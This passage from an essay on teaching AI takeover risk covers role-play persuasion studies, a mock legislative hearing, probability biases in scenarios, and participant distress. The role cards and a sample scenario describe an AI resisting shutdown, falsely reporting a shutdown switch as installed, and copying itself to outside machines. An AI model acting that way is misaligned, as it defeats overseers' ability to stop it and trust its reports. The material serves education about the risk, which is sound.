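People who have to argue for a position tend to move towards it. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, summarise two experiments by Janis and King in which people improvised a speech for a view they disagreed with. The speakers' private opinions shifted towards that view, more than those of people who only listened to the speech or read out a prepared version. Janis and King thought speakers convince themselves by rehearsing arguments and thinking up new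 ones.

Festinger and Carlsmith argued instead that people change their minds because saying something they don't believe is uncomfortable unless they have a good excuse. They gave Stanford students an hour of dull tasks, such as turning pegs, and paid some of them to tell the next person that the tasks were enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to +5, students paid one dollar later rated the tasks at +1.35, those paid twenty dollars rated them at −0.05, and a control group that had told nobody anything rated them at −0.45. On their account, twenty dollars was a good excuse, and a teacher's instruction would be one too. If this were the only reason people changed their minds, an assigned role in a classroom should have little effect.

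Assigning people a role shifts their beliefs towards it, though only modestly among experienced debaters. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions, where organisers assign sides at random and teams get 15 minutes to prepare. Before the debates began, debaters were already more likely to believe factual claims that suited their side, and more confident that theirs was the stronger case. On each measure, the two sides differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen debater arguing for the motion would be more favourable to it than a randomly chosen opponent about 57 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. The average effect in laboratory studies was about five times as large.

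Neither an hour of debate nor a tenfold increase in the reward for accurate answers closed the gap. This was partly because debaters had put more work into arguments for their own side, an explanation close to the one Janis and King proposed.

Having to argue a position mostly helps students understand the subject, because they can't rely on a vague impression when they have to produce reasons. After the debates, participants reported knowing more arguments for the other side than they had before. But knowing those arguments did not bring the two sides together, which is a problem for balance. A student who plays the takeover witness may go home more convinced of the danger only because the teacher happened to give her that role.

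Asking participants to argue against their own view is a partial remedy. In *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, Greenwald (1969) told 50 Ohio State students that they would write an essay for either general or specialised university education, and first had them judge ten arguments from both sides. He scored their judgements from −10 to +10. Students with opposite opinions were 8 points apart when they expected to defend their own view, but less than 2 points apart when they expected to argue against it, so preparing to argue the other side seems to have made them fairer judges. Their opinions also shifted towards their assigned side, although the experiment ended before anyone wrote an essay.

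The groups had only 10 to 15 students each, which is too few to show that anyone had become impartial. People may also find it harder to be fair about human extinction than about the curriculum. Still, a teacher can easily give the main roles to students who disagree with the positions they will argue. Janis and King's result is also a reason to keep role cards short, so that students have to find their own words.

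### A 90-minute version

The version below is for 24 students. Nobody has tested it, but each change addresses one of the problems above. The students consider a bill of one sentence:

> No company may sell or use in this state an AI agent that works unsupervised for more than a day, unless an outside tester has confirmed that people can shut down every copy of it within an hour.

Four pairs of students are witnesses:

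| Witness | Could AI take over? | Position on the bill |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety researcher | Yes, and explains how | For |
| Computer scientist | No, because people would stop it | For, as ordinary product safety |
| Company representative | Perhaps | Against, because one state can't contain a system that spreads online |
| Hospital doctor | Doubts it | Against, because it will delay useful tools |

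Rahmati and Shamsi divide the debate into "doomers", who want restrictions, and "boomers", who don't. Students who argue in those two camps may come to think that believing in the danger is the same as wanting regulation. In this mock committee, each belief about AI takeover is held by both a supporter and an opponent of the bill.

One student takes the chair and the other 15 sit on the committee. Each represents a district with one main worry taken from the Oklahoma roles, such as jobs, copyright, privacy or the climate, and asks the witnesses what the bill would do about it. The committee therefore still hears about other harms from AI, but somebody has to make the takeover argument and somebody has to answer it. These are the role cards for the two witnesses who do that:

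> **AI safety researcher.** You test AI systems. You don't think AI will hate anyone. Training rewards finished work, so you worry that a system may learn to protect its work from interruption, even by people who want to switch it off. You explain how this could happen in one company and why it might then spread too far for anyone to stop, and you say which step you are least sure of.

> **Computer scientist.** You accept that AI will keep improving and that some systems will misbehave, but not that people will fail to stop them. You argue that harm happens when somebody uses a system, and that hospitals, banks and courts can restrict or stop that use. A system can't remove those limits by improving its own design. Say what evidence would change your mind.

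The second card draws on Narayanan and Kapoor. A hearing avoids part of their objection to writing rival scenarios, because the computer scientist can dispute the premises without having to write a story about 2035.

| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | First ballot, in students' own names. They vote on the bill and write two sentences on whether an AI system could do serious harm that nobody had asked it to do, and how |
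| 5–20 | The teacher hands out roles. Witnesses prepare and committee members write a question each |
| 20–40 | Each pair of witnesses speaks for four minutes |
| 40–55 | The committee questions them |
| 55–62 | The researcher and the computer scientist each state the other's argument, and the other corrects it |
| 62–65 | The committee votes in role |
| 65–85 | Debriefing, out of role |
| 85–90 | Second ballot, with the same questions as the first |

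The teacher can look through the first ballots while students reread the bill and, where possible, give each witness role to a student who disagrees with that witness. With school pupils, a volunteer should play the researcher. The debriefing can be shorter than after a crisis game because there are no secret moves to reveal.

The teacher should count the witnesses' second ballots separately. Suppose the bill has 12 supporters before the hearing and 15 after it. If the three new supporters are committee members, the arguments may have persuaded them. If all three are witnesses who had to speak for the bill, the result may only show that arguing for a position can make people favor it. The students' written sentences are better evidence of comprehension than their votes, because a student can vote the same way twice and give a much better reason the second time.

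A written assignment can also separate a student's role from her own views. Colarusso's *Artificial Intelligence and the Law* describes a law course for autumn 2026 in which students act as legislators and argue the merits of AI bills. They write a memo briefing a hypothetical legislator and attach an author's note giving their own views. In a class on AI takeover, the memo could show whether a student can explain the dispute, and the note would let her disagree with the memo.

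### What World Climate achieved

The most thoroughly measured similar exercise is World Climate, which is about climate change rather than AI. Participants join one of six delegations to United Nations climate talks. The facilitator plays a UN official, gives a short presentation on climate change and asks the delegations to agree on emissions, forests and money. A computer model, C-ROADS, calculates the effect of their pledges in about a second.

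In the organisers' experience, the first round of pledges always falls short. The delegations often pledge that emissions will peak between 2030 and 2040 and then fall slightly, and many participants are surprised that atmospheric carbon dioxide keeps rising. The facilitator compares the atmosphere to a bathtub, which keeps filling as long as more water runs in than drains out. The delegations then negotiate again.

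Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018), in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, studied 39 sessions in eight countries with 2,042 participants, whom they surveyed before and after. All the averages rose, on scales from 0 to 1:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that humans cause climate change | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Understanding of how carbon dioxide accumulates | 0.33 | 0.50 |
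| Knowledge of the impacts | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Urgency, including worry and anger | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Hope | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Intention to act | 0.81 | 0.85 |

These effects are small, between 0.20 and 0.38 standard deviations. The gain on accumulation is the most impressive, because even highly educated adults often get this wrong, though half the participants still did afterwards. Americans who opposed government regulation of markets gained at least as much as those who favoured it, which is encouraging for teaching a politically mixed class.

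Without a control group, though, we can't tell how much the role-play contributed. The facilitator presents the impacts on slides and explains the bathtub directly, so an ordinary lesson might have worked as well. In the experiment on everyday AI problems, people in the control conditions learned nearly as much about fairness as those who used the simulation. Rooney-Varga and colleagues argue from earlier research that lectures about climate change have little impact, but they leave a direct comparison with the role-play to future work. Members of their project team, which includes people who developed the simulation, ran 29 of the 39 sessions. Only 42 per cent of participants provided usable answers to both surveys. More than half had chosen to attend, although those who had no choice showed similar gains.

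One result is probably weaker than it looks. Among the third of participants who began with the least sense of urgency, the average rose from 0.59 to 0.69, while among the top third it slipped from 0.88 to 0.87. Rooney-Varga and colleagues suggest that the simulation was effective for people who started with little engagement. But some people score unusually low on a first survey by chance, and they would tend to score higher on the second even without the simulation. A control group would have shown how much of the rise was due to this effect.

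Participants who gained urgency or hope became keener to learn more and to act, but gains in knowledge had no significant link with either kind of motivation. A campaigner might be content with motivated participants, but a teacher whose class leaves a mock AI hearing eager to act still has to check whether the students can explain why an AI might resist being switched off.

The gains may last. *Interactive Role-Play with Climate Policy Simulation Can Motivate Evidence-Based Climate Action* (Rooney-Varga, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) reports that gains in knowledge and engagement persisted over six months among 1,246 participants in a related simulation. But ZSI's *Exploring role playing as a tool for climate change engagement* found no significant overall change in students' climate beliefs or willingness to join in activism after a single role-play session. Students who said they had enjoyed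 the discussion were more likely to express a strong belief that climate change is real, but they may have enjoyed it more because they already believed this.

A committee on AI takeover has no equivalent of C-ROADS to show participants that their expectations were wrong. In the version above, the researcher and the computer scientist restate each other's arguments instead, because each can at least tell when the other has misunderstood.

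None of these studies compares a classroom legislature with an ordinary lesson, which is the comparison a teacher most needs. A teacher with two parallel classes could make a rough comparison by running the hearing in one, having the other read and discuss the same role cards for 90 minutes, and giving both classes the same ballots.

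## Keeping vivid stories from distorting probabilities

The mock committee's ballots cover how an AI could do serious harm, but not how likely that is. Audiences also want to know the odds, and many people form an opinion about them while absorbed in a scenario or just after losing a crisis game. A detailed story can make an event seem more probable than it is. But people also tend to underrate dangers they have never pictured, so leaving the story out can mislead them too. An organiser has to guard against both errors without knowing the true probability.

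### Why a longer story can seem more likely

Under the conjunction rule, the probability that two events both happen is never higher than the probability of either one: P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Every future in which spies steal an AI system that then takes over is also one in which an AI takes over, but an AI could also take over without being stolen. Someone who thinks the theft story is more probable than an AI takeover of any kind has committed the conjunction fallacy.

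Professional forecasters do this too. In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). Some estimated the probability of an event in 1983, and others estimated the probability of the same event together with a possible cause. Tversky and Kahneman also asked Canadian students a question of this kind.

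| Event in 1983 | Who answered | Event alone | Event with a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47%, with a Soviet invasion of Poland |
| American oil consumption falls by 30 per cent | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36%, with a dramatic rise in oil prices |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | 3.1%, with a Californian earthquake causing it |

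The figures are geometric means, so a few very high answers can't dominate them. In every row the longer story should have the lower number. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the effect was smaller for oil because a fall in consumption already makes people think of prices. If so, a story distorts estimates most when it supplies a cause that its audience would not have thought of.

They found that adding a motive had the same effect. Students read about a smuggler under police investigation and ranked the likelihood of several things the police might conclude about him. When one possible conclusion was that he had killed an employee, 23 per cent of students ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. The figure was 50 per cent when the conclusion was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police.

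One motive in the argument for AI takeover is that an AI might resist being switched off because it could not then finish its job. Few people would think of this unprompted, but it sounds reasonable once somebody says it. Listeners who had overlooked the possibility are right to raise their estimate that an AI will resist. But they are wrong if they think an AI is more likely to resist for this reason than to resist at all.

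In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the lesson to predictions about the future by asking readers how many details their favourite futurist adds. A commenter on the essay replied that knowing about the fallacy doesn't tell you how to correct a number. If the two groups in Istanbul had compared answers, they would have known that at least one was wrong, but not which. The mention of Poland may have inflated the second group's estimate, or it may have reminded them of a danger that the first group had forgotten. Relations did not break down in 1983, but the odds were so low that this doesn't show which estimate was better.

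Some ways of asking the question reduce this error. Tversky and Kahneman had students estimate what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65 per cent of students made it higher. When students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55 before estimating how many met both conditions, 31 per cent made the mistake. When the question asked for a number out of 100 men instead of a percentage, 25 per cent made it. With both changes, 11 per cent did.

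The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many such biases disappear when people think in frequencies. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. The drop from 65 to 25 per cent supports Gigerenzer, though a quarter of the students still made the error. An organiser can make both changes by asking about 100 possible futures, and about the parts before the whole. The futures are hypothetical, though, so nobody can survey them the way a doctor can survey 100 men.

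### One unlikely story, many routes

Someone who gives each of Carlsmith's six steps an 80 per cent chance gives all six together a 26 per cent chance. If she adds a detail that she thinks has a 10 per cent chance, such as the year it happens, the probability falls to 2.6 per cent. A scenario as detailed as AI 2027 therefore has almost no chance of coming true exactly as written.

A reader can be right that every AI takeover story is unlikely and still badly underestimate the risk of a takeover. Suppose there are twenty ways in which AI could take over, each with a probability of 0.5 per cent, and no two can both happen. Each story is then 99.5 per cent likely to be false, but the chance that one of them comes true is 10 per cent. If the routes are independent and more than one can happen, the chance of at least one is about 9.5 per cent.

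When an estimate of total risk adds up the chances of 20 routes to catastrophe, small errors in each chance can change the total a lot. Few people can tell by intuition whether something has a 0.5 or a 0.1 per cent chance. If each route has a 0.1 per cent chance, the total is 2 per cent, but someone who rounds each one up to 1 per cent gets a total of 20 per cent.

Merely listing the ways an event could happen can change how likely people think it is. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen American death had natural causes, and the average answer was 58 per cent. Other students separately estimated the shares due to heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and their figures added to 73 per cent. Tversky and Koehler explained that "unpacking" an event brings to mind cases that people would otherwise overlook or underweight. A workshop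 that lists twenty routes to an AI takeover will therefore probably raise participants' estimates of the risk, whether those were too low or too high, and one that lists twenty ways of stopping an AI would probably lower them.

Dividing a single route into stages can have the opposite effect. Suppose someone splits each of the six steps in two and again assigns 80 per cent to every one because that feels confident enough. Their estimate for the same event falls from 26 per cent to 7 per cent. To stay consistent, they would have to assign about 89 per cent to each half-step. People may also judge a late step as if it had to happen in today's world. The fifth step, in which people fail to stop the AI, may look unlikely now, but the estimate should assume that companies have already released systems that seek power, and so that some precautions have already failed. A chain of steps also leaves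 out every other route to the same outcome, such as a takeover by a system that escapes before any company releases it.

Estimating an event in stages can also make the result too high. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) propose that people overestimate how likely an outcome is when a question states it together with a condition, such as whether oil will cost more than $85 a barrel if Iran stops supplying it. Once people have read the outcome, they easily see how the condition could lead to it. The question "If some AI systems seek power, how likely are people to fail to stop them?" has the same form. Because nobody knows which of these errors is larger, it is probably best to estimate the whole event first, make a second estimate from the stages, and then ask why the two differ.

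### What imagining an event does to estimates

The older experiments suggest that people think an event more likely once they have imagined it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought him more likely to win than the others did. Another 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had been champions the year before. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to expect an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but their predictions of the team's record were no different.

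Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found that people asked to imagine winning a contest or being arrested then believed more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe.

Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985), people were asked to imagine having an illness. Those given symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch the illness, while those given symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to.

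This effect could easily matter for how people judge the risk of AI takeover. Thanks to the *Terminator* films, almost anyone can picture a robot with a gun, but an AI agent that exempts its own jobs from an emergency shutdown switch is hard to imagine, like the inflamed liver. If a facilitator asks newcomers to imagine how AI might take over, they may find that they can't and leave less concerned than when they came. It is better to give them a mechanism to examine.

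*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991), a review of such studies, argues that imagining is one example of a more general effect. To explain or imagine something, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it would fit the evidence. They neglect the alternatives while they do this, and are more confident afterwards. If Koehler is right, a crisis game should have a strong effect, because players spend an afternoon assuming that the first four steps of the argument have happened.

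The effect has not held up well in more recent tests. In *A Terrible Future*, Bø and Wolff (2019) randomly assigned 277 people in Norway to four groups. One group vividly imagined sitting in a restaurant on a foreign holiday and hearing explosions and gunfire. The second imagined that this had happened on a past trip, the third thought about terrorism in general terms, and the fourth did no imagining. All four groups then rated the risk of six kinds of terrorist attack abroad, and the groups' ratings did not differ.

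Bø and Wolff wondered whether terrorism was already so vivid that imagining it added nothing. In *I Can See Clearly Now* (2020), they therefore studied climate change, comparing floods, which people find harder to picture happening to themselves, with extreme temperatures. Imagining a personal episode again made no difference to perceived risk, however easy the event was to picture. In a pilot survey of 840 tourists in Bergen, people who found the consequences easier to imagine did think them more probable (a correlation of 0.44), but perhaps they had more often pictured what they already expected.

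These experiments were preregistered, meaning the researchers published their hypotheses before collecting data, so their results deserve more trust than the older ones. But they didn't repeat the older experiments exactly. Bø and Wolff asked about risk, which combines how likely something is with how bad it would be. They also planned the terrorism study to detect an effect of half a standard deviation, so they could have missed a smaller one. A few minutes of imagining probably has a small and unreliable effect on estimates. Nobody seems to have measured how playing a minister for four hours affects them.

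Imagining can also make people more accurate. Sinclair and colleagues (2021) found that people judged pandemic risks better after an exercise that paired facts with imagined consequences (MCAB Lab, *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks*). But that exercise could use known infection rates, whereas a facilitator explaining AI takeover has no agreed probability to present with the story.

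### Whether fiction counts as evidence

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky objects that when he brings up advanced AI, the first thing he hears more than half the time is a comparison with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. A novelist invents events and chooses the ones that make a good story, so they are not a sample of what happens in the world. A hundred films about killer robots therefore provide no more evidence than one. Expecting people to beat the machines because they usually do in films is the same mistake. The ending of a crisis game depends on rules that somebody wrote, so it isn't a sample of the world either.

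Yudkowsky has since co-written a takeover story, the one about Sable. This isn't a contradiction as long as readers judge the argument the story illustrates and don't treat the story as another reason to believe it.

If people took his objection too far, though, they would rely only on what has already happened, which is also a poor guide. In *The Availability Heuristic*, Kitzmann and Mistele quote the geographer Robert Kates, who studied how people prepare for floods. He found that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that managers worried about, because managers couldn't imagine a flood unlike any they had known. No AI has ever taken over, so someone who relies on experience in this way will put the chance of a takeover near zero, whatever it really is.

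Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could be highly misleading as a main tool for estimating probabilities, but useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on its probability. That seems a sensible rule for a class. A coherent story is a good answer to someone who says an AI could not possibly take over. But if the story raises someone's estimate from 2 to 20 per cent, they should be able to name a route to takeover that it revealed and they had left out.

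### Where caution gave the wrong answer

People who discount vivid forecasts of AI have recently predicted its progress badly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of progress with what various groups had predicted. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

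Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI's progress. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median guess was that AI would first solve a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected. By September it had scored 94 per cent.

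Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd attributes some of his errors to often forecasting something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also says he did not fully appreciate that, on a steady logarithmic trend, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark is as big a step as one from 10 to 20.

He counts AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, even though progress has been slower than in the story. It underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. So one of the most vivid accounts of the near future was also one of the best about its pace. This doesn't show that vividness makes forecasts accurate, since AI 2027 was also based on extensive work on trends and numbers. But a reader who had discounted it for being dramatic would have ended up further from the truth.

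None of this is evidence about extinction. Rapid progress makes the first of Carlsmith's steps more likely, but it doesn't show whether the resulting systems will seek power or whether people will be able to stop them. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and he notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. An organiser can use his figures with students like dvd's, who thought that AI had barely changed in three years, but they won't help with someone who accepts that AI is progressing quickly and still doubts that it will take over.

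### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger from AI, for a study called *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and the wider effective altruism community suggested the eleven specialists in the concerned group. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours, and the median concerned participant for 31.

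At the start, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.10 per cent. At the end, they were 20 and 0.12 per cent. Many participants said that even these changes were not due to the arguments they had heard.

Each group understood the other's case and could summarise it well. Both also expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of work, and the concerned group gave 88 per cent. Todd's evidence about superforecasters therefore matters less here than it might seem. The groups did disagree about speed. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about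 how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would still be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

The wording of the question exaggerated the disagreement. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, and included major falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction, the concerned group's median estimate was 40 per cent and the sceptics' was 30 per cent. Many sceptics considered their own estimates of existential risk worryingly high.

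The sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps, as the conjunction rule suggests, while the concerned group gave them more weight. But the concerned group also seem to have applied the rule, because they thought survival depended on a long chain of steps. A commenter on the institute's summary pointed out that their own list of arguments began with the claim that "non-extinction requires many things to go right", which was missing from the sceptics' account of the concerned group's position.

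Suppose there are three safeguards against takeover, they fail independently, and everyone agrees that each has a 90 per cent chance of working. If humanity needs all three to work, the chance of disaster is 27 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If any one of them is enough, it is 0.1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Two people could therefore agree on how reliable each safeguard is and still be about as far apart as the two groups were. A facilitator whose audience is split could ask whether people think all the safeguards must work or just one.

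The institute also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring the groups' views closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even that answer was expected to close only about 1 percentage point of a gap of more than 20. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory, so a recorded incident is probably more persuasive to a sceptical audience than another argument.

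The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so their results don't show how the public would react. Newcomers, like many of those at the Harvard talk, change their estimates much more easily. Still, eight weeks of careful discussion changed these informed participants' estimates very little, so a facilitator should be suspicious when a single evening shifts a whole room's estimates by 30 points.

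### What someone means by "10 per cent"

People who work on AI call their estimate of the chance of catastrophe their "p(doom)". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports several of these estimates. They reached a huge new audience after a researcher who resigned from Anthropic accused leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI causes extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly".

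These figures cover different outcomes and time periods, so they can't be compared directly. Things could go really badly without humanity going extinct, and Hubinger's estimate covers only ten years. If the risk were 10 per cent in every decade, the cumulative risk over seven decades would be about 52 per cent (1 − 0.9⁷). "Doom" can also include catastrophes other than an AI takeover, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon. Anyone who quotes such a number to an audience should state which outcome it refers to and by when.

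The number itself is harder to interpret. Nobody can check a single estimate of the chance of human extinction the way they can check a weather forecaster, whose 10 per cent forecasts should be followed by rain about one time in ten. One person may have reached 10 per cent by multiplying the probabilities of six steps, while another may mean that she has no idea but can't rule it out. Axios observes that inside an AI lab 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear a safety warning, as if Boeing's head of safety had announced before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

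The outsiders are being reasonable. Someone who sincerely can't rule out a disaster has a reason to take precautions, however vague the estimate, and Hubinger stressed that he meant what he said. But people would expect an aircraft maker's figure to rest on tests and past crashes, and nobody has such data for AI takeover. A facilitator can show how uncertain an estimate is by asking for a range as well as a number. "Ten per cent, and I'd be surprised if it were under 5 or over 20" expresses more confidence than "10 per cent, but it could be anything from almost zero to a half".

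### A procedure for estimates

The procedure below adds about half an hour to the scenario or game. It uses the changes in wording that helped Tversky and Kahneman's students. Nobody seems to have tested it on AI takeover.

1. Before the story, everyone writes down a private estimate for the whole category: "Of 100 possible futures that start from today, in how many do AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes by 2100?" They add a range and one sentence of reasons. Nobody reads these aloud, because the first number that people hear tends to pull the others towards it.
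2. The group reads the scenario or plays the game.
3. The group reads a rival scenario, equally detailed, in which the danger appears and people deal with it. If the facilitator can print two versions of the handout, half the group should read the rival first.
4. Everyone divides 100 futures among the four rows of the form below.
5. Everyone compares the total of the first two rows with their original estimate, and writes down what changed and why.

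| By 2100 | Number of futures |
|---|---|
| AI takes over, roughly as in the story | |
| AI takes over in some other way | |
| People build AI capable of taking over, and keep control | |
| Nobody builds AI capable of taking over | |
| Total | 100 |

The form has two rows for takeover, one of them for the story, and the total for takeover is their sum. This prevents the conjunction fallacy, because no one can rate the story as more likely than takeover in general. The form also has two rows for everything else, because Tversky and Koehler found that people tend to judge an outcome more likely when it is split into specific kinds. A form with five kinds of takeover and a single row for "none of these" would probably raise the estimates for takeover.

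The rival scenario needs just as much work as the original. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors took a defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence more seriously when they could easily imagine other people who would match. "The authorities intervened in time" gives a reader nothing to imagine. A rival to the earlier story about the emergency switch might go like this:

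> The agent doesn't install the switch on the machines that run its longest jobs, but reports that the work is complete. The older system approves the report. Four months later, an insurer refuses to cover a hospital until an engineer has pressed the switch and seen every copy stop. When an engineer tries it, some copies keep running. The company has to warn its other customers, and the regulator orders a recall. By then the agent has copied itself to eleven machines outside the company. Engineers find nine within a week, and the last two when somebody questions an electricity bill. A year later, most hospitals have gone back to simpler software.

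The facilitator should point out that this story is no more likely to happen exactly as written than the one it responds to. It also doesn't represent the views of everyone who doubts the takeover argument. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that both stories assume too much from the start, and people who agree with them can put their futures in the fourth row.

People's reasons for changing their estimates matter more than the numbers. "I had assumed that the company could see everything the agent did" is a good reason to raise an estimate, and "I had forgotten about insurers" is a good reason to lower one. Someone who can write only that the story felt real should wait a week and estimate again. The man next to Ana went from 20 to 60 per cent, and on this form he would have had to explain why. If he had written that the machines in the game obviously hated us, the facilitator would have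 known that he was estimating the likelihood of something nobody had argued for.

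## Preventing distress

Someone who leaves a crisis game believing that AI will probably take over may well be frightened, and some fear is a normal response to sincerely believing this. Organisers therefore can't promise that everyone will go home calm, but they can realistically aim to avoid harming participants. To do that, they need to distinguish ordinary worry from harm, and the difference shows mostly in the days after the session.

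### Worry and harm

Ana was appalled by her own estimate of 10 per cent, but she formed an opinion about safety testing and carried on with her life. Worry of this kind can be intense. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother, Molly Kinder, who was walking home from her children's school when she read AI insiders' warnings of human extinction on social media and stopped abruptly in the street. Her reaction to the alarming news was strong, but nothing about it suggests illness.

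Psychiatrists have only begun to work out when anxiety about AI becomes an illness. Jo (2026), in *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, reviews the research and concludes that this anxiety is a source of stress that can worsen existing problems, not a separate diagnosis. Jo finds little evidence that it causes mental illness by itself. A clinician should ask whether the fear is out of proportion to the real threat and how it affects the person's sleep, work and relationships.

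The first of these questions is nearly useless for AI takeover, because a facilitator who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent will think a participant's fear excessive, while one who puts it at 25 per cent will think the same fear reasonable. Both can use the question about consequences, since someone who has barely slept for a week needs help whichever estimate is right. The table below restates the signs Jo lists as things an organiser might see or hear about.

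| | Passing worry | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| During the session | Looks tense, gets upset or makes jokes, but still follows the discussion | Panics, or goes silent and can't rejoin |
| That evening | Talks about it and reads a little | Searches for AI news for hours, or keeps asking a chatbot for reassurance |
| Two weeks later | Thinks about it now and then, and may have changed a plan | Sleeps badly, avoids friends, or has stopped studying because there seems to be no point |

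Withdrawal is the easiest of these signs of distress to miss. People usually comfort a player who cries, but few notice when a quiet player leaves early and doesn't answer messages.

Surveys about climate change show why it helps to ask about daily life as well as worry. In the research behind Orygen's *Three in four young people say climate change is affecting their wellbeing*, 30 per cent of young Australians were in a group that mainly felt worried about people and the planet and sad about species dying out. Others reported effects on their everyday lives or their safety, and mental health was poorer in the groups that climate change affected more severely. Vice's *56 Percent of Young People Think Humanity Is Doomed* covers a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, in which 45 per cent said distress about the climate affected their ability to function normally. Both surveys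 rely on people's own accounts of a different danger, so they don't show how many would react this way to AI.

### *The Day After*

The closest analogy to a takeover film is *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about a nuclear war. According to Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers*, 62 per cent of the televisions in use on the night it aired were showing it. Its director, Nicholas Meyer, wanted to make something more like a public service announcement about the horrors of fallout than a "good" film. Before the broadcast, much of the public argument was about how the film would affect its viewers.

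Opinion polls taken after the broadcast of *The Day After* concentrated on government policy, and reports of them gave the impression that the film had done very little. But people can keep their opinion of a policy while feeling much worse. In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) also asked about feelings, surveying the same people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. After the broadcast, people reacted more passively to the idea of nuclear war. They thought they had less chance of surviving one and were less inclined to want to. They also had less faith that their political actions could help prevent it. Yet more of them intended to do something against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film.

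Schofield and Pavelchak call these reactions "depressive in nature". The phrase describes a gloomy, passive response to one subject rather than clinical depression, since a person can think a nuclear war would be unsurvivable and still sleep well.

Many of the changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak infer that the controversy contributed to the film's impact. This is plausible, but other news from the same weeks could also have affected both groups. If the controversy was responsible, organisers should take as much care over the posters and emails as over the exercise, since far more people will see them.

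### School shooter drills

A school shooter drill is more like a role-play than a film is, because pupils act out the disaster instead of only watching it. Some American schools have used simulated gunfire, fake blood and actors playing masked gunmen, sometimes without telling anyone in advance. The campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety and the Georgia Institute of Technology studied the effects together, and Everytown announced the results in *Active Shooter Drills Could Further Increase Depression, Stress, Anxiety for Months* (2020).

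The researchers asked volunteers at a gun violence prevention organisation for the dates of drills at their local schools. For 114 schools in 33 states, they collected nearly 28 million public posts from the three months before and after each drill. The posts came from people who followed the school on Twitter or lived in its district, and from related communities on Reddit. Software classified each post by whether its wording suggested high stress or anxiety, and separately by whether it suggested depression.

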